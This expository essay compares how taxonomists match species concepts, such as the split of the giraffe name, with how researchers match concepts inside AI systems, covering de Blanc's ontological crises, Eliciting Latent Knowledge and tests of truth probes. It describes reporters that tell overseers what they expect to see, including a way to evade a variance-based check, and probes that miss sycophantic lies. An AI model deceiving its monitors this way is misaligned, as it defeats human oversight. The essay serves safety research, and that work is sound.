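The relation can also depend on whether taxonomists compare definitions or lists of members. Franz and Thau (2010), in *Biological Taxonomy and Ontology Development*, describe two experts on the weevil genus *Perelleschus*, one working in Central America and one in South America. The experts define the genus by the same features but list no species in common, so their definitions are equal and their lists are disjoint. Franz and Thau recommend recording both relations. They also doubt that computers will ever fully automate this work, because a match that is close enough for an ecologist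 may be too loose for someone studying how the weevils evolved.

### The giraffe's name

Zoologists traditionally called all giraffes *Giraffa camelopardalis*. In 2025, after reviewing giraffes' genes, bones and geography, specialists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) recognised four species. According to IUCN's *SSC Quarterly Report* (2025), *G. camelopardalis* now refers only to the northern giraffe, which lives in scattered populations from Niger to East Africa.

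Marneweck, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *State of Giraffe 2025*, estimate that there are 7,037 northern giraffes, 20,901 reticulated giraffes, 43,926 Masai giraffes and 68,837 southern giraffes. The name *Giraffa camelopardalis* used to cover all of these roughly 140,700 animals and now covers only the northern giraffes, about 5 per cent of them. Someone who combined old and new records by name would wrongly conclude that this recovering species was in catastrophic decline.

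The northern giraffe kept the name because of the type. The original type was a living giraffe that a traveller illustrated in 1553 and no museum ever collected. *Giraffa camelopardalis (Linnaeus, 1758)* (2020), a formal description of the species, replaced that type with a skin and skeleton from Ethiopia. If the type had been a giraffe from Namibia, the southern giraffe would have kept the name and the northern one would have needed a new one.

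The 2020 description also lists Somalia in the species' range, but IUCN assigns Somalia's giraffes to the reticulated species. The name *G. camelopardalis* therefore seems to have had at least three meanings, each narrower than the one before. Taxonomists distinguish such meanings by adding "sec." (Latin for "according to") and the source after the name. *G. camelopardalis* sec. IUCN 2025 includes only some of the giraffes in the traditional *G. camelopardalis*, and anyone who knows this can correctly combine records that use the two meanings.

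Labelled examples can anchor a concept in an AI system in much the same way. If a person and a model both classify an object as a diamond, their concepts of diamond overlap. If each also classifies as a diamond something that the other does not, neither concept contains the other. Agreement on even a million examples would not prove that the two concepts are equal.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

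de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to match concepts by comparing whole models of the world. The aim was to let an agent keep its goal when it replaces the model that defined it, as a diamond-making AI must when it learns that atoms have nuclei.

de Blanc considered models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model says how the agent's actions move it between states and what the agent sees in each one. The method looks for a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's states, and a second map ψ in the other direction. If U gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state *s* is U(φ(*s*)), averaged over the possible results if φ is uncertain.

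To choose the maps, de Blanc asked how well each model could stand in for the other. Let T₀ and T₁ be the tables of movements in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ the tables of what the agent sees. Good maps should make

T₁ ≈ ψT₀φ and A₁ ≈ A₀φ

as well as the corresponding formulas in the other direction. To predict movement in the new model, the agent can then translate its state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the result back.

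In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. The best maps from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the old model with the same end of the new one, so the agent would still go to the right-hand end. The middle location of the five had no exact counterpart, and φ, the map from the new model to the old one, split it almost evenly between the old model's two middle locations. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old model's second location from the left, the new second location would have a value of 1 and the new middle location about 0.5.

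de Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large models. It also uses only the structure of the two models. If the corridor were a ring of identical locations, every rotation of the map would fit equally well, and the agent would need at least one labelled location, much as a species name needs a type.

The method can also go wrong when the old model is too simple. Suppose the old model of a vault has two states. Either the diamond is there and the camera shows it, or the diamond is gone and the camera shows an empty stand. The new model adds a state in which a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. If all three states persist, de Blanc's formulas translate the new state as "the diamond is there", because that old state predicts the same image, and the agent would count the theft as a success.

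### The translator and the simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied a harder version of the vault example. People know that a thief could fake the video, but they can't always detect a fake. An AI system chooses actions to protect the diamond, using a *predictor* trained to forecast what the camera will show. A thief's trick affects the forecast, so the predictor must have represented the trick somewhere. Engineers add a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal representation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond there?"

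The reporter learns from cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. It could learn to translate what the predictor represents about the diamond into an answer, or to predict what a person would say after watching the video.

| What happens | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
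| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two cases reliably, so both reporters can score perfectly in training. Rival classifications can likewise fit all the characters a taxonomist has already recorded. If people mislabel some cases, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a reason that training would favour the translator anyway. A simulator needs a model of how people reason, while a translator needs only something like a dictionary, so engineers might be able to favour the translator by penalising complexity. But the dictionary may have to grow as the predictor becomes larger and more alien, while the model of people stays the same size. Beyond some point, the penalty would then favour the simulator.

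Engineers could instead reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, since the simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this could fail. The simulator could vary its answers without becoming more honest, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

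Part of the problem is that the predictor and a person may have different ontologies. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only about whether the diamond is in the vault or in the thief's bag. Translating between these is easy, because the reporter only has to check which region contains the diamond. Christiano and colleagues worried most about cases where the predictor's internal workings don't divide into anything a person would recognise as a concept.

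### A detector for true statements

The criteria for natural categories suggest five tests of a proposed match. A detector should classify examples the same way after a harmless change of coordinates, work on kinds of examples that weren't used to find it, and agree with detectors found by independent methods. Changing the internal pattern it reads should change the model's behaviour in the right way. The detector should also match the human concept in cases that the concept's usual substitutes would classify differently.

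Truth is a good concept to try, because researchers have studied it heavily and a reliable detector would help with the reporter problem. They usually look for it with a *linear probe*, which multiplies the numbers in one layer by a set of weights and adds the results. The probe classifies a statement as true if the total is high. Researchers choose the weights using statements they have already labelled true or false. These weights define a direction, often called a truth direction.

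### Changing the coordinates

Stretching a layer's numbers, which the next layer's weights can often cancel, can reverse the verdict of a *mean-difference probe*, which subtracts the average representation of false statements from that of true ones and measures new statements along the result. Here is an imaginary layer with two numbers:

| | Original | Second number tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Average true statement | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
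| Average false statement | (−1, −1) | (−1, −3) |
| Difference | (2, 2) | (2, 6) |
| New statement | (2, −1) | (2, −3) |
| Score | 2 | −14 |
| Verdict | True | False |

Researchers can remove this fault the way Mahalanobis distance does, by adjusting for the covariance within the true statements and within the false ones. This adjustment requires known groups, which taxonomists often lacked but the labels supply here.

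*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) concludes that different tasks have truth directions at right angles to one another, based on probes trained on three language models and several sets of questions. Stretching a layer's coordinates changes those angles, so a right angle alone is weak evidence that the tasks involve different concepts. The paper also reports that probes trained on one task often fail on another. This is stronger evidence, because stretching the coordinates doesn't change a probe's errors if the researcher transforms its weights to match.

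Passing the test proves little, though. A detector for long sentences could pass it too.

### Trying new kinds of statement

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts and tested them on negated statements. It measured the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. From the fourth layer on, this probability was nearly 1 for the simple facts. But in layers 4 to 10 it was about 0 for the negated statements, so the probes almost always ranked the false statement above the true one.

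A probe that checked whether the words belonged together would do the same. "Paris" and "France" belong together in both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France". In the taxonomists' terms, such a probe's concept overlaps with "true statement", but neither contains the other. Probes from the middle layers did well on both affirmative and negated statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated, so the failure may be due as much to the model and the layer as to probes in general.

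Two papers tested probes on larger changes than negation. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found that probes worked across three sets of general-knowledge questions but did much worse between different kinds of task. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reported more encouraging results. It tested probes on definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics, and found that they generalised well across most domains. They failed on sycophantic lies, which tell people what they want to hear, and on "expectation-inverted" lies, where the usual expectation of honesty is reversed.

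A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* takes this as confirmation that some truth directions are general, alongside others that work in only one or a few domains.

Training a probe on several subjects together doesn't by itself show that it has found something they share. Suppose a model has separate truth signals for geography, medicine and law, each of which is zero in the other two subjects. A probe trained only on geography would be useless for medicine, but one trained on all three could add the signals together and get every statement right without finding anything the subjects share. Testing it on chemistry would reveal this. If researchers have already trained the probe on every kind of statement they have, they need a new kind to test it.

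The paper also separates general directions from narrower ones by erasing concepts from the representation, which gives further evidence for general directions. Together, the studies suggest that language models have some fairly general representation of truth, but that a probe trained on one kind of statement may find something narrower.

### Finding it another way

Some methods don't need labels. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) describes how Burns and colleagues looked for a direction that treats a statement and its negation consistently. If *p* is the probability that the detector gives to "true", the requirement is roughly

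*p*(statement) + *p*(negation) = 1

Agreement between this method and a labelled probe is encouraging, because mistakes in the labels can't have affected both. But both can still be wrong in the same way. A person who is wrong about everything in history can be consistent, accepting each false statement and rejecting its negation. Consistency therefore can't distinguish what is true from what some consistent person believes, so a simulator could pass this test as easily as a translator.

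The rate of agreement can also be misleading. Two detectors that each get 95 per cent of statements right must agree on at least 90 per cent of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 90.5 per cent. Researchers therefore learn more by comparing the detectors on unfamiliar kinds of statement and checking whether they make the same mistakes.

A matching direction in another model is a further kind of agreement. *Correctness Is a Direction* credits Marks and Tegmark with finding linear truth directions across several families of models. Researchers would have to rule out common origins in the models' weights and data before counting these directions as separate discoveries.

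### Changing the concept inside the model

A detector can read information that the model never uses. *Causal abstraction* tests for use by comparing the network with a simple model stated in human terms. A researcher pairs each variable in the simple model with a pattern in the network, and then changes both members of a pair in the same way. If N(*i*) is the network's state after change *i*, H(*j*) is the simple model's state after the matching change *j*, and τ translates the network's state into the simple model's variables, the match requires

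τ(N(*i*)) = H(*j*)

for every pair of matching changes.

Suppose a network adds three numbers and, in the simple model, it adds the first two and then the third. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, and separately on 4, 5 and 6. The researcher then copies the pattern that should represent the sum of the first two numbers from the second run into the first. If the match is right, the first run will now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it still outputs 6, the pattern may contain the sum, but the network doesn't use it to produce the answer.

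To test a truth detector, a researcher could give a model a sentence saying that a museum opens on Sundays, then change the pattern from "true" to "false". If the model uses the pattern to represent truth, it should stop recommending a Sunday visit but still be able to report that the sentence was about a museum. If the change only makes the model say "false" when asked about the sentence, the pattern may just control that word.

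A representation in an AI can have the right effects without matching the human concept. For example, a model that represents what a person would believe might also change its recommendation when that belief changes. Hewitt's steering vectors, found by deliberate search, controlled a model in ways unlikely to reflect its ordinary concepts. And if a researcher allows τ to be complicated enough, τ can do the calculation itself, so almost any network will seem to match the simple model.

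### When truth and its substitutes separate

A detector trained on easy statements may have learned a substitute for truth. The table compares truth with two possible substitutes.

| Statement | True? | Do the words usually go together? | Do many people believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rome is the capital of Norway | No | No | No |
| Paris is not the capital of France | No | Yes | No |
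| Lightning never strikes the same place twice | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two statements can't distinguish the three possibilities, and adding more like them wouldn't help. The third separates truth from familiar combinations of words, and the early-layer probes failed on statements of this kind. Separating truth from popular belief requires a statement like the fourth.

When a model lies sycophantically, the truth differs from what the listener wants to hear, which may be why probes trained on other statements missed these lies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also found that post-training, the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant, moved sycophantic lying further from the other types of truth. A detector that worked before post-training might need retesting afterwards.

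Another possible substitute is the kind of speaker. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes Joshi and colleagues' proposal that models learn from text to group truthful characters separately from untruthful ones. A probe might then detect whether a passage sounds like a truthful character. Researchers could check this by testing the probe on mistakes by careful scientists and true statements by habitual liars.

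All these cases depend on somebody knowing the right answer, but people can't label the most important case in the vault. Researchers can imitate that case on a small scale by giving the labellers less information than they have themselves. The labellers might watch one camera while the researchers keep the recording from a second. The researchers can then use that recording to check whether the detector's output depends on where the diamond is or on where the labellers believe it is. A detector that passed would deserve more trust, but it might still fail when an AI system represented something that no researcher understood.

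### When the human concept is unclear

The tests so far depend on people knowing what they mean by "true". They often do, but "France is hexagonal" is close enough to true for a schoolchild drawing a map and wrong for a surveyor. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true in the stories, although no such person lived there. If a probe trained on facts about the world classifies the Holmes sentence as false, it may have matched one human concept of truth but not another.

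Some vagueness is harmless. People disagree about whether a log is still a tree, but they can learn a lot about trees without settling the question. A detector that is uncertain about the log may match the human concept better than one that is always confident.

Purpose is more troublesome, because two people can both use a word clearly and still need different detectors. Suppose a seller says that a car has had only one owner, but doesn't mention that the owner was a taxi company. A fact-checker would want the detector to classify the statement as true, while someone monitoring an AI system for deception would want the detector to flag it.
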